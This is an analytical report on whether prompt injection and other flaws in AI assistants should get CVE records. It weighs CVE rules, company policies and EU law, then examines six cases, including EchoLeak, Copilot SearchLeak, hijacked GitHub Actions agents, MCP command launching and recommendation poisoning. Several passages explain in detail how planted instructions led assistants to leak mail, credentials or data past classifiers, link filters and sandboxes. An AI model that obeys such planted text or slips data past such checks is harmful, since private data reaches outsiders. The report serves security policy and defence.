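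If an objection to a CVE record is valid but the CNA won't change the record, a CNA of last resort marks it "disputed" and adds the reasons. The CVE Program also warns that a patch doesn't prove there was a vulnerability, since it may only have fixed an ordinary bug. So if a maker quietly changes an assistant's behaviour after a report, the researcher still has to show a security impact.

In January 2026 the CVE Board (2026), which oversees the Program, discussed a case in which a maker had decided that a report did not describe a vulnerability. A second CNA took up the dispute on the researcher's behalf and eventually published the CVE itself. Board members agreed that unclear guidance had made the dispute worse. They also noted that the widely quoted 72-hour limit for assigning a CVE starts only when someone has decided that a vulnerability exists, not when the report arrives. A maker can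 therefore take much longer than three days to decide on a report that is still private.

Few published CVE records are disputed. Tod Beardsley, a member of the CVE Board, reported the counts in runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026). Of 40,480 CVE records numbered for 2025, 120 were marked as disputed in early January 2026, and CNAs had rejected another 18 after a dispute. For 2024 the figures were 105 and 82, so the share of disputed records that were rejected differed a good deal between the two years. Beardsley couldn't tell whether disputes are rare because most records are sound or because the process discourages people from filing them.

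Some disputes over CVE records are never resolved. In October 2025, the CVE Board (2025) considered letting a group with several perspectives make final decisions, but some members preferred to show both sides in the record and let readers judge. Showing both sides suits language-model cases quite well, because a company that has given an agent access to its payroll may reasonably care about a flaw that a hobbyist ignores. But it helps only people who read the explanation, not those whose software imports just the score.

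### Six rules applied to language models

The current rules, version 4.2.0, use "MUST" for a requirement, "SHOULD" for a recommendation and "MAY" for a free choice. Most of the rules that decide language-model cases are recommendations, so two careful CNAs can reach different answers without breaking a rule.

Under rule 4.1.2, CNAs should not call something a vulnerability if it has no security impact. A stranger's email that turns a summary into pirate verse (outcome A) therefore gets no CVE, but one that lets the stranger steal mail can. The slanted summary (outcome B) is harder to classify because it gives the attacker no new access. It would qualify only if the CNA decides that the product has an implicit security policy against letting strangers slant a summary.

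**Insecure defaults (4.1.3).** CNAs should treat a default setting as a vulnerability if it enables direct exploitation, or if its effect on security is surprising or poorly documented. Suppose a coding agent's default settings let any web page it reads trigger commands without the user's approval. Those settings appear to enable direct exploitation, but CNAs may decide otherwise if a default is "consistently well-documented and widely-known". OpenClaw's maintainers document defaults of this kind, so a CNA could defend either decision about them. If a user turns off a sandbox that is on by default, and the documentation explains the risk, the CNA should not treat this as a vulnerability.

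Under the August revision, if a maker changes a default to address a vulnerability, other CNAs should accept that the old default was a vulnerability. This gives a maker that wants to avoid a CVE a reason to describe a safer default as a product improvement.

**Imperfect mitigations (4.1.6).** Getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation technique should not count as a vulnerability, so rewording an attack until an injection classifier misses it should not count either. The exceptions are when the technique is fundamentally ineffective or when the maker's implementation has a specific flaw. For example, a bug that makes the classifier skip every attachment over a certain size can get a CVE.

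When a reworded attack goes on to steal mail, this rule is consistent with the rule on security impact if the CNA assesses the theft separately. Evading the classifier gets no CVE, but the path that let private mail reach a stranger can get one. GitLab's CVE-2024-3303, for example, is based on the result of an injection. According to CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, which is an entry in a project's task tracker.

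Under rule 4.2.3, a CNA must not refuse a CVE solely because the product uses AI or runs in the cloud. If a chatbot shows one customer another customer's question, its maker can't refuse a CVE on the grounds that language models sometimes leak. The maker can still refuse a CVE for a jailbreak under another rule, such as the one on imperfect mitigations.

**Shared specifications (4.2.14).** Many agents connect to tools through a common protocol. Suppose the protocol puts each tool's description into the model's context window, so a malicious tool can plant instructions there. If a program can use the protocol securely, for example by keeping unapproved tools away from the model, the CNA must assign a separate CVE to each program known to be vulnerable. If no secure use is possible, it must assign a single CVE to the protocol. If the CNA isn't sure which case applies, it should assign a separate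 CVE to each program.

Under rule 4.2.12, however, a CNA that can't tell whether two issues are independently fixable should assign one CVE for both. With twenty affected agents, the first rule would produce twenty records and rule 4.2.12 only one. The first rule should probably prevail because it is more specific to shared protocols, but the rules don't establish which takes precedence.

Although no current model reliably separates instructions from data, rule 4.2.14 does not justify a single CVE for all prompt injection, because developers have safer ways to use a model. For example, they can avoid giving a model that reads untrusted text any tools that can send data out. Each vulnerable product therefore needs its own assessment.

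**Doubtful cases (4.4.3).** A CNA that still can't decide after a good-faith effort should "err on the side of assignment", so that people have a common name for the problem. Outcome B could therefore get a CVE even though its security impact is arguable. If consensus then forms about such "vulnerability-like" issues, the CVE Program must consider changing its rules.

Assigning CVEs in doubtful cases has a drawback. In late October 2025, the CVE Board (2025) discussed a growing volume of weak and unconfirmed reports, including some produced with AI. Members suggested a separate marker from the "disputed" tag to show whether anyone had validated a finding. That would help with attacks that work one time in fifty, because readers could distinguish a CVE that nobody has reproduced from one that the product's maker rejects on principle.

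### Should a model itself ever get a CVE?

NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and much of the software that runs models on them, argues in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* that models should almost never get CVEs. It says a model is a file of numbers that does nothing until a framework loads it and an application gives people access to it. NVIDIA compares this with blind SQL injection, in which an attacker extracts a database's contents one bit at a time. The database works as designed, and engineers blame the application that let the attacker send the queries.

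NVIDIA applies the same reasoning to attacks on AI. If someone copies a model by asking it a huge number of questions, the service should have controlled access or revealed less detail in its outputs. If a jailbreak works, the application failed to catch the hostile input. If a malicious model file runs code when someone loads it, the fault is in the file format or the loading software.

It proposes two tests for a CVE on a model:

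1. Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property?
2. Is the problem specific enough to this model that a CVE would help users find and fix it?

NVIDIA expects the answer to both questions to be no in almost all cases. Its one exception is a model that an attacker has poisoned during training, for example so that a hidden trigger makes it misclassify an image. A CVE might help in that case because people can identify the affected file and stop using it.

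The second test is mostly sensible. Users would learn nothing from a CVE saying that their model can be jailbroken, because other models can be too. The rule on imperfect mitigations leads to the same result. But the CVE Program doesn't require a flaw to be unique to one product, since a protocol with no safe use gets its own CVE. The program also tells CNAs to assign a CVE whether or not a fix exists, while NVIDIA says CVEs are for "discrete, fixable weaknesses".

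The first test fits the rules less well. A product can work as its maker intended and still be vulnerable, as the rule on insecure defaults shows. Suppose a company publishes a model that repeats a working password from its training data whenever someone asks for it. NVIDIA would say the model is behaving as expected and the surrounding system should protect the data, but anyone who downloads the model can run it without that system. The password's owner has suffered a loss of confidentiality, and the company can retrain the model and tell people to replace the old file. Under the rules, there is a good case for giving that finding a CVE.

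NVIDIA's preferred remedies also weaken its distinction between models and systems. It lists differential privacy among the protections to apply "at the system level", but developers usually apply it while training a model, to limit how much the model reveals about any one record. Fixing a flaw this way would then require training a new model, which makes it odd to insist that the flaw was outside the model.

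For poisoned models, the rules support NVIDIA's exception but don't require it. If someone has modified a product to make it malicious, CNAs may treat it as a vulnerability, but they must not give a CVE to general-purpose code that was malicious from the start. By analogy, a respected company's model could get a CVE after an attacker tampered with it, but a model that criminals built for fraud could not.

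A CNA can use NVIDIA's tests to think through a hard case. But rule 4.2.3 forbids a decision based only on the type of technology, so the CNA can't treat the article's title as a rule and reject every report about a model.

### The playbook that CNAs were promised

The CVE Program has been trying to produce more specific guidance for AI since August 2024, when it set up an AI Working Group. In an early survey, the group's members disagreed about which cases deserved a CVE, and the results were "surprisingly mixed", according to CVE Board minutes. The group published a blog post in February 2025 (CVE Program, 2025) and expected to have a first draft of a playbook by 7 July (CVE Board, 2025).

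Keller's *No CVE, no problem* reports that the group concluded early on that a prompt injection would generally not get a CVE if it only evades detection, but could if it produces a conventional weakness, such as exposing personal data. This is close to the reading of rules 4.1.2 and 4.1.6 that separates the evasion from the theft.

The working group presented its draft to the Board on 1 October 2025. The draft was meant for organisations that release products containing AI, and covered prompt injection and flaws in how software loads model files. The group stressed that most problems arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves, which supports NVIDIA's general point without ruling models out. The Board asked for clear criteria for assigning CVEs and discussed whether to publish the final version as a white paper or a blog post.

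The Program doesn't appear to have published the playbook since. The August 2026 rules list other documents that CNAs may need, such as the policies on disputes and on products that no longer get updates, but no AI playbook. The notes from the CVE Program's (2026) July forum on AI-enabled vulnerability discovery don't mention one either. CNAs therefore have to apply the general rules to AI, although the revised wording on defaults and mitigations addresses some of the same issues.

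### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) for its own products. Its CVE policy, dated 20 November 2025, excludes "AI model safety vulnerabilities", including jailbreaks, hallucinations and ways around its content policies. OpenAI generally assigns CVEs for flaws in software it distributes, but generally not for flaws on its own servers. A flaw must also be exploitable and important. Misconfigurations and fixes that only add another layer of defence don't get CVEs.

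OpenAI's exclusion of jailbreaks is easy to reconcile with the CVE rules, since refusal training is an imperfect mitigation. Its exclusion of server-side flaws is harder to reconcile with them. The CVE Program recommends a CVE for any confirmed vulnerability that is within a CNA's scope and will become public, even if customers don't need to do anything. It also has a tag for products that exist only as hosted services, which would be pointless if such products never got CVEs. Microsoft has published CVEs for leaks in its hosted Copilot assistants. OpenAI probably excludes server-side flaws because it repairs its servers itself, so its customers have nothing to install.

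OpenAI's policy probably counts as a refusal announced in advance, so once someone publishes a serious flaw on OpenAI's servers, a researcher can ask a Root to decide whether another CNA should assign the CVE. The policy doesn't clearly break the rules, though. The recommendation is only a "SHOULD", the ban on excluding cloud products applies only when the type of technology is the sole reason, and the word "generally" leaves room for exceptions.

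The effect is large because most people use ChatGPT through OpenAI's servers. An attack that steals a customer's data through a hosted agent may get no CVE, while a less serious flaw in a program that OpenAI distributes may get one. Differences in CVE counts between AI companies therefore mostly reflect how each company assigns CVEs.

### How many CVEs concern AI?

CVEs for attacks on models used to be rare. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) identified only one entry for a flaw in a machine-learning model in the US National Vulnerability Database as of September 2022. That flaw let an attacker copy the model in Proofpoint's spam filter and use the copy to get past the filter. Under today's rules, a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) would have to decide whether this was a specific flaw in Proofpoint's product or a way around an imperfect filter.

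*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025), presented at the AISec workshop, looked for vulnerabilities involving AI among about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025. Several AI agents sorted the records, with one proposing a category and another criticising the choice. The agents then matched the attacks on AI to a list of attack types published by NIST, the US standards agency.

| Category | Share of CVEs | Approximate number |
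|---|---|---|
| Conventional flaws in the AI supply chain | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Attacks on AI itself ("adversarial AI") | 0.52% | 670 |
| All AI-related CVEs | 1.57% | 2,010 |

Among the AI-related records, conventional flaws in AI software outnumbered attacks on AI itself by two to one. CVEs for attacks on AI became more common from 2024. Some of NIST's attack types still appeared in few records, and Maugeri called for more research on them and more detailed reports.

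The small share may understate how common attacks on AI are. CNAs exclude many of them by design, and a record that describes a prompt injection as a faulty confirmation prompt is easy to misclassify from its short description. Maugeri therefore recommends adding full advisories and other sources to future studies. The figures also predate the surge of AI-related findings in 2026, including most of those against OpenClaw.

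### What depends on the label

A CVE, the word "vulnerability" and a place in a bounty programme have different consequences, although researchers often argue about them together.

| Consequence | Does it depend on a CVE? |
|---|---|
| Alerts from security scanners | Usually, because scanners match installed products to CVE records |
| Patch deadlines | Often, because customers' rules and official lists refer to CVEs |
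| Notice to users | No, but a CVE makes the flaw public and easy to find |
| Bounty reward | No. It depends on the programme's scope |
| Legal protection for the researcher | No. It depends mainly on the maker's disclosure policy and on national law |
| Reports to EU authorities | No. It depends on the law's own definition |

Keller, whose employer Zafran sells tools for managing such risks, argues that flaws without CVEs are scattered across blogs and advisories, so customers struggle to recognise duplicates, compare severity or set repair deadlines. Keller advises customers to keep their own register of AI weaknesses and to expect that some will never get a patch. For weaknesses without a patch, customers can restrict what an agent's tools may do.

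An agent's misbehaviour that has no CVE is unlikely to trigger an official deadline for fixing it, however much damage it does. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, and identifies them by CVE. According to runZero, CISA's directive BOD 26-04 introduces a three-day deadline for remediation and uses the catalogue to set priorities by risk. Such directives bind US civilian agencies, and many companies follow them voluntarily.

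Customers of a hosted product need notice of a flaw more than they need a patch, because they can't repair the maker's servers but may need to replace passwords or find out what an attacker read. OpenAI publishes a list of its confirmed CVEs, so a server-side flaw without a CVE may not appear there. Data-protection law can still require a company to tell people about stolen personal data, whatever the company calls the flaw.

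Researchers need legal protection before they know whether a finding will qualify for a CVE, and a CVE obtained later gives them public credit at most, but no legal immunity. A maker's promise not to sue may not cover excluded work such as jailbreaks. CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release “Best Practices” Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* reports that CISA, the US National Security Agency and agencies in Japan and the Netherlands have issued guidance on disclosure programmes, including advice on setting the scope of testing.

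### The EU's own definition

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of the products it covers to report any vulnerability in them that attackers are actively exploiting. This duty doesn't depend on CVEs or bounty rules. The Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU, together with remote services that a product needs in order to work.

The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. This is broader than the CVE Program's definition because it does not require a particular kind of harm or a broken security policy. A language model's tendency to follow planted instructions is plainly a susceptibility, so a product could have a vulnerability under EU law even if its maker's policy classes an injection as expected behaviour.

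The duty to report is much narrower and applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability in a system without its owner's permission. A researcher who demonstrates outcome C on two test accounts doesn't trigger it. If criminals use the same attack to steal a customer's mail, the maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of it and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure becomes available. The maker must send these reports to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and must also inform affected users.

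The Act probably covers an assistant with an installed app, even if the model runs on the maker's servers, but not a chatbot that people use only through a website. It exempts software that volunteers develop without any commercial activity. It is unclear how the Act treats a jailbreak, because the person who exploits the weakness is an authorised user and the harm may fall on people with no connection to the product.

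### Can makers define problems away?

A model's maker writes its own threat model, decides which boundaries to promise, judges reports against those promises and is then the first to decide whether to assign a CVE. Each refusal saves it work and bad publicity. Critics see a conflict of interest, and some evidence supports them. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* reports that experts at a workshop saw strong incentives against disclosing AI flaws, because such flaws attract so much attention. Where no norms exist, organisations "may actively prefer to avoid learning about vulnerabilities" in their AI systems.

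Piao and colleagues found that AI companies' rules most consistently accepted vulnerabilities in AI systems (91%) and most often excluded problems related to AI features (50%). Companies updated their rules only after researchers had described the risks and real incidents had occurred. This pattern is consistent with the charge, but also with an honest belief that a feature's side effects aren't security flaws.

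Makers reply that someone has to define what a product promises, and that they know its design best. A threat model published in advance lets researchers predict whether a finding will count as a vulnerability, which case-by-case rulings would not. Makers also need a way to refuse bad reports. Participants in the CVE Program's July 2026 forum, many of whom handle reports for a living, complained of more findings with no demonstrated impact and more that ignored a product's threat model. Outsiders can also be wrong. VulnCheck, for example, assigned CVE-2026-35021 to Claude Code and later withdrew it.

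The CVE rules limit makers' power over whether a finding gets a CVE. If a maker says a vulnerability exists, other CNAs should agree, but no matching rule applies when a maker denies one. The definition of a vulnerability covers implicit policies, so leaving a promise out of the documentation doesn't remove it. Since August 2026, a CNA must offer a way to request a CVE without accepting terms that restrict what is needed to assign and publish it. A maker that insists on a restrictive confidentiality agreement loses its right of first refusal.

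The charge is stronger where a warning can get a flaw classed as expected behaviour. A CNA may decide that a dangerous default is not a vulnerability if it is both well documented and widely known. Makers can meet the first condition with a paragraph in a manual. For the second, a CNA should ask for evidence that ordinary users understand the default, and a line of help text is not enough.

The appeals process also favours makers in practice. A dispute starts with the CNA responsible for the product, which is often the company that refused to assign a CVE. The researcher has to put the case in writing and perhaps argue it at three more levels, usually without pay. The leading AI companies may not be able to check each other either. Under the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, an AI company can assign CVEs for flaws it finds in other organisations'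 products, but not if the supplier is itself a CNA. The pilot is meant to prevent duplicate and mistaken records, but it also stops a rival that finds a flaw in an OpenAI product from using its new role to overrule OpenAI.

Nobody can yet measure how often makers misuse their position. The CVE list contains disputed and rejected records, but a report that a maker closes as expected behaviour usually leaves no public trace. Several people at the Board's January 2026 meeting argued for a shared system to track disputes and the history of each assignment. If that system also recorded the reasons for refusals, outsiders could check whether a maker applies its threat model consistently.

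## How do the criteria fare on disputed cases?

In six disputed cases from 2025 and 2026, the verdicts mostly matched whether harm had been demonstrated. Companies accepted or paid for reports in which an outsider got someone else's data or credentials. They were much less willing to call something a vulnerability when it affected only the person who typed the input, when the damage depended on how another company had built its software, or when an attack skewed an assistant's advice without stealing anything.

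### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's email, files and chats. It closely resembles outcome C, in which an assistant sends private mail to a stranger. Anyone who could email an employee could carry out the attack by putting instructions in the message, and the employee didn't have to open it. When the employee next asked Copilot a work question, Copilot might retrieve the email along with the company's own documents and follow the attacker's instructions. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains that Copilot then put private data into the web address of an image. The employee's browser sent the data out when it tried to load the image.

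Anything in Copilot's context window could leak this way, including earlier messages in the conversation and files that Copilot had fetched. The attack got past four safeguards. Microsoft's injection classifier missed the email because the instructions in it seemed meant for a human reader. A filter that removes outside links from Copilot's answers missed the link used in the attack. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but one belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that could fetch content from elsewhere. Copilot normally cites the documents it used for an answer, but it didn't cite the email.

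No password or permission check failed, because Copilot read only what the employee was allowed to read. Ravia calls the problem an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text got the model to use trusted data without the user's consent. Ravia compares the email to a program with few rights that gets a more powerful program to open files for it, which is Hardy's confused deputy again. But the list of approved image addresses, which ordinary code enforced, did fail, so an assessor could accept EchoLeak on conventional grounds without deciding whose instructions a model should follow.

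Microsoft accepted the report and published it as CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025) write in *EchoLeak* that Microsoft received the report in January 2025, made the first repairs in April, completed the fix in May and published the CVE on 11 June. They describe the patches as an emergency measure, although the full fix came about four months after the report. Microsoft made the changes on its own servers and found no sign that anyone had used the attack against customers. According to Ravia, no setting available to a customer's administrators would have prevented the attack.

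### The leak through Copilot Enterprise Search

A year later, Microsoft fixed a similar leak in Copilot Enterprise Search, which finds information in a company's mail, calendars and files. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes how an attacker could send an employee a link by email, chat or any other channel. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so tools that block suspicious links were unlikely to stop it. When the employee clicked, Copilot treated text in the link as the employee's request and carried it out. In the demonstration, the researchers' server received the title of one of the employee's emails, and email titles often contain login codes.

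The attack combined three weaknesses. Copilot acted on the text in the link, its interface briefly displayed unsafe content before a filter neutralised it, and Bing, an approved source of images, would contact an outside server on request. Varonis found that the attack needed all three, so fixing any one would have stopped it. The second and third are well-known kinds of web flaw.

EchoLeak depended on a model failing to distinguish a stranger's email from its user's wishes. In the search leak, the product presented the attacker's words to the model as a request from the user, so even a model that never obeyed outside documents could have followed them. Developers can also fix that fault in ordinary code, for example by making Copilot wait until the user has read the request and pressed Enter. That makes the search leak easier to classify as a vulnerability. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot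 Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* reports that Microsoft described the flaw as command injection, a category much older than language models.

Microsoft assigned CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June, according to The Next Web, and fixed the flaw on its servers. Assessors agreed that it was a vulnerability but scored it differently. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave it 6.5 because the victim had to click, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 and counted no user interaction. If harm to confidentiality is high, there is no other harm and the scope is unchanged, FIRST's formula gives 6.5 with user interaction and 7.5 without it. The higher score is hard to defend, since nothing happened until the victim clicked.

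### Russell's findings in Copilot

In January 2026 the security engineer John Russell published four findings about Copilot that Microsoft had declined to treat as vulnerabilities. According to a summary by the IT company TecnetOne, Russell used direct and indirect prompt injection to make Copilot reveal its system prompt, got a file of a forbidden type past the upload filter by disguising it as text, and ran commands in the isolated Linux environment where Copilot executes code.

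Microsoft replied that the findings crossed no security boundary, affected only the user's own session, and gave nobody extra privileges or unauthorised data. HackingPassion reports that Microsoft closed the cases with the words "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities". The verdict led to no fix because Microsoft did not consider the findings vulnerabilities.

Microsoft's bug bar does not count a leaked system prompt as a vulnerability. OWASP points out that attackers can work out many of a product's instructions without a leak, by watching how the product responds.

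The upload filter is a harder case because its importance depends on its purpose. If Microsoft blocks certain files to protect its servers, bypassing the filter could be the first step in a serious attack. Russell showed that Copilot could rebuild and analyse the disguised file, but not that the file harmed anything outside the session. On that evidence, Russell bypassed a mitigation.

Copilot is designed to run code in the isolated environment, so running commands there matters only if the code can get out. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, disclosed three more ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without a click, one of which used the same kind of environment. It was supposed to have no network access, but Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, reports that the researchers got around this restriction and sent confidential data to an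 outside server. Microsoft rated that flaw Critical, with a CVSS score of 8.6.

*Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes another attack that went much further than Russell's. It began when a user asked Copilot about a malicious document. The attacker could then send further requests into the user's session, read the answers and decide what to ask next. In both attacks, an outsider reached another person's data, while Russell's commands ran in Russell's own session and stayed in the sandbox.

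Russell answered Microsoft by pointing out that Anthropic's Claude rejects the same inputs. This is a good reply to people who defended Copilot by saying that no language model can reliably separate instructions from data, because if a competitor's product refuses an input, Microsoft could probably make Copilot refuse it too. But Claude's refusal doesn't show that accepting the input hurts anyone, and Microsoft's stated reasons were about harm and boundaries, not technical feasibility.

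Microsoft's argument about the user's own session is weaker for indirect injection. TecnetOne mentions a Word document with hidden text that made Copilot behave erratically and crash. A stranger who sends such a document to an employee interrupts the employee's work, which is a loss of availability. The loss is probably small, since the employee can start a new conversation, but it affects someone other than the attacker.

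### Three agents in GitHub Actions

GitHub Actions runs automated jobs for a code repository, such as testing each proposed change. Some teams use these jobs to run AI agents that review changes or respond to contributors. The jobs often have access to credentials, such as the key a team uses to pay for the model. In April 2026 The Register reported that researchers had hijacked three such agents, from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, and could use them to steal credentials.

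The attacker was an outsider who could write something for the agents to read, such as a comment on the project. On a public project, the attacker can be anyone with an account. The agents were supposed to read such text, so the attack used a normal part of the product. The agents may have needed some of the credentials to do their jobs. But a contributor has no right to see the project's keys, so an agent that reveals them in response to a contributor's comment clearly fails the information-flow test.

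All three companies paid the researchers but handled the problem quietly. The payments are consistent with the companies' published rules. GitHub, for instance, accepts reports of its coding agent reaching a secret outside the agent's assignment. But a payment doesn't prove that a company considers a finding a vulnerability, as Anthropic's $100 rewards for documentation warnings show.

The quiet handling is harder to justify here than for a hosted chatbot. When Microsoft fixes Copilot on its servers, every customer gets the fix. In GitHub Actions, each team chooses which version of an agent its jobs run, and some may keep an old version for months. Those teams need to know that the old version is unsafe and that they should replace any credentials that might have leaked. A CVE would let security scanners warn some of them automatically. Without a prominent announcement, users also have trouble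 finding out what each company changed.

The companies could reply that the team is responsible, because it chose to let strangers' text start a job that had access to credentials. VulnCheck accepted a similar argument when it rejected CVE-2026-35022, which also concerned automated runs of Claude Code. A careful team can withhold credentials from jobs that outsiders trigger, or have a maintainer approve each job before it runs. But a team can take these precautions only if it knows about the danger, and VulnCheck relied on a warning in Claude Code's help text. Companies that want to rely on this argument therefore have more reason to publicise the attack.

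### A protocol that launches commands

Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools through small programs called servers. If a server runs on the user's own computer, the AI application starts it by running a command stored in the application's settings. The security company OX Security called this design a flaw because anyone who controls that setting can make the computer run a different command. Anthropic answered that the behaviour was expected, which implies that the protocol needs no security fix.

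Whether the design harms anyone depends on who can change the setting. Consider three applications that all follow the protocol:

- A developer adds a tool to an application on their own laptop. The developer could already run any command there, so the setting gives them no new power.
- A company hosts an AI service and lets customers type in the command that starts a tool. The company's server then runs it. A hostile customer can take control of a machine that may hold other customers' data.
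- A web page misleads a coding agent into changing its own settings, and the application launches the new command without asking the developer. A stranger now has control of the developer's computer.

Anthropic's answer is convincing in the laptop case. The hosted service and the coding agent have vulnerabilities, but their developers can fix them by checking who supplied a command before running it, which requires no change to the protocol. The CVE rule for shared specifications also supports giving each vulnerable application its own CVE rather than assigning one to MCP, because MCP can be used safely.

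OX Security's position is stronger as an argument about prevention. If many developers make the same mistake with a design, improving the design may protect more people than correcting each application. Better defaults made SQL injection rare on websites, and Anthropic could similarly change the software kits that developers use to support MCP so that they block unapproved commands by default.

Such a change would break applications that start their tools in unusual ways. A list of approved commands also gives incomplete protection, because many ordinary programs can be made to run other code. If Anthropic said the change fixed a vulnerability, the CVE Program's rule on changed defaults would count against the company's claim that the old behaviour was acceptable.

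### Assistants that learn to favour a company

Some companies use a "Summarize with AI" button on their websites to plant favourable notes about themselves in visitors' AI assistants. The button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request that asks for a summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that note, it may favour the company in conversations weeks later.

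Microsoft, which calls this AI Recommendation Poisoning, examined links in email traffic over 60 days. It found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in industries including health, finance and legal services. The companies were all real businesses, and one sold security products. Free tools for making the links are advertised as a way to get noticed by AI assistants, much like search engine optimisation.

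The boundary here is between what a company says about itself and what the user has asked the assistant to remember. A company may call itself trustworthy on its own website, but it has no authority to record that opinion as the user's preference. The user did click the button, but only to get a summary, and most people don't inspect a link's full address before clicking.

There is little evidence of harm. Microsoft counted attempts and found that their effect varied between assistants and over time. Its most serious examples are hypothetical, such as a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier after reading an assistant's skewed analysis. A researcher could get better evidence by comparing an assistant's recommendations with and without the planted note.

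Microsoft treats the practice as a threat but not as a vulnerability with a CVE. It compares the planted notes to adware, refers to MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, and shows security teams how to search for suspicious links. For its own assistants, it lists mitigations such as prompt filters and better separation of outside content from users' instructions. Microsoft 365 Copilot users can view and delete its saved memories. Microsoft says that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour.

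Microsoft's bug bar has no severity rating for attacks that only influence a model's output, so it doesn't show how Microsoft would classify a researcher's report of a planted note. The rating affects the reward, since the company's Copilot bounty offers up to $8,000 for "inference manipulation", the category that includes prompt injection, but nothing at the lowest severity.

A planted memory can also be part of a conventional attack. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* describes flaws Varonis found that exposed the contents of emails, files and calendars. One let a web page plant instructions in Copilot's memory when a user asked Copilot to summarise the page. The instructions remained even after a password change. Varonis reported the flaws in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed the data theft the following August.

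### Boundary, harm or ease of repair?

The table below lists the companies' verdicts alongside the three factors that might explain them. Four of the six cases involve Microsoft, so the sample is better evidence of Microsoft's practice than of the industry's.

| Case | Did a boundary fail? | Harm to someone other than the attacker | Was a fix available? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | No access check failed, but the limit on image addresses did | Private data reached an outsider | For the way out, yes. For the injection, no | Accepted |
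| Search leak | No access check failed, but the interface let unsafe content run | Private data reached an outsider | Yes | Accepted |
| Russell's findings | No | None shown | Probably, since Claude refuses the inputs | Declined |
| GitHub Actions | Yes, if the project never meant contributors to see its keys | An outsider could steal credentials | Partly, by withholding credentials from some jobs | Paid for, handled quietly |
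| Model Context Protocol | Only in some applications | An outsider could run commands, but only in some applications | Yes in each application, but costly in the protocol | Expected behaviour |
| Recommendation poisoning | Arguably | Attempts to skew advice, with no measured losses | Partly | A threat to mitigate |

The harm criterion explains Microsoft's verdicts best. The search leak and recommendation poisoning start in almost the same way, with a link that supplies a request the user didn't write. Microsoft gave a CVE to the search leak, which stole data, but treated recommendation poisoning, which skewed advice, as a marketing abuse. If Microsoft had judged only whether an outsider's words were treated as the user's, it would have given both the same verdict.

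Access boundaries explain these decisions less well. Copilot used only the employee's own permissions in both EchoLeak and the search leak, so a strict company could have closed both reports, but Microsoft accepted them. Microsoft cited both boundaries and the lack of harm when it turned Russell down, so we can't tell from that case which reason was decisive. The sandbox flaw in ReLeak doesn't separate the two reasons either, because the network restriction failed and data also escaped.

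Anthropic's verdict on MCP depended on whose job it was to control who can run commands, not on harm alone. Running commands on someone else's computer is one of the most serious kinds of attack, yet Anthropic called the design expected. The damage occurs in applications that let the wrong person choose the command, and other developers wrote many of those applications.

Ease of repair seems to have had little effect on Microsoft's verdicts. Russell's inputs may have been the easiest to block, but Microsoft declined the findings. Researchers reported the three ReLeak flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026, and Microsoft assigned all three a CVE, even though it took until 15 November, at least 87 days, to fix one of them. Difficulty may have mattered more for MCP, since a change to the protocol could affect every application that uses it. But Anthropic could have answered that the behaviour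 is expected whether or not it considered the difficulty, so we can't tell from this case how much weight it gave to that.

### What the fixes closed

Microsoft's fixes mostly closed the routes by which data left Copilot, but strangers' text could still direct the assistant. EchoLeak sent data out through a Teams service, and the search leak sent it through Bing. In ReLeak, researchers found three routes: Bing images again, documents that Copilot had created, and the code environment. Each attack began with an email that Copilot processed as instructions, and Faisal reports that Microsoft's injection defences stopped none of them.

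Microsoft had fixed the search leak by the middle of June 2026, yet ReLeak, reported only weeks later, also used Bing. ReLeak may have used a different feature of Bing, or Microsoft may have fixed the search leak by repairing another of its three weaknesses. Either way, Copilot could still pass data to an outsider through an approved Microsoft service.

The method used to start the search leak wasn't new either. Varonis had already used a link with a built-in request against the personal version of Copilot, in an attack it called Reprompt, and was surprised that the method also worked on the business version. UC Today's *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path* makes the same criticism of the June fix, that it closed the route Varonis had documented but left the underlying design unchanged.

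EchoLeak is a partial exception. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft reportedly gave customers ways to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts. This keeps an outsider's text away from the model, but Copilot's answers then leave out relevant mail. Reddy and Gujral also recommend a "hard separation" inside the prompt, but the tags they propose for outside text are only a mitigation, because the model can ignore them.

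The case for closing exits first is still good, because ordinary code can block a known exit every time, but finding all the exits is hard. When Microsoft let Copilot display images, create files and run code, each feature gave data another way to leave. An information-flow system that checks only an agent's tool calls would have missed EchoLeak, because the data left when the browser loaded an outside image while displaying an answer. To stop it, the system would have to treat loading that image as sending a message.

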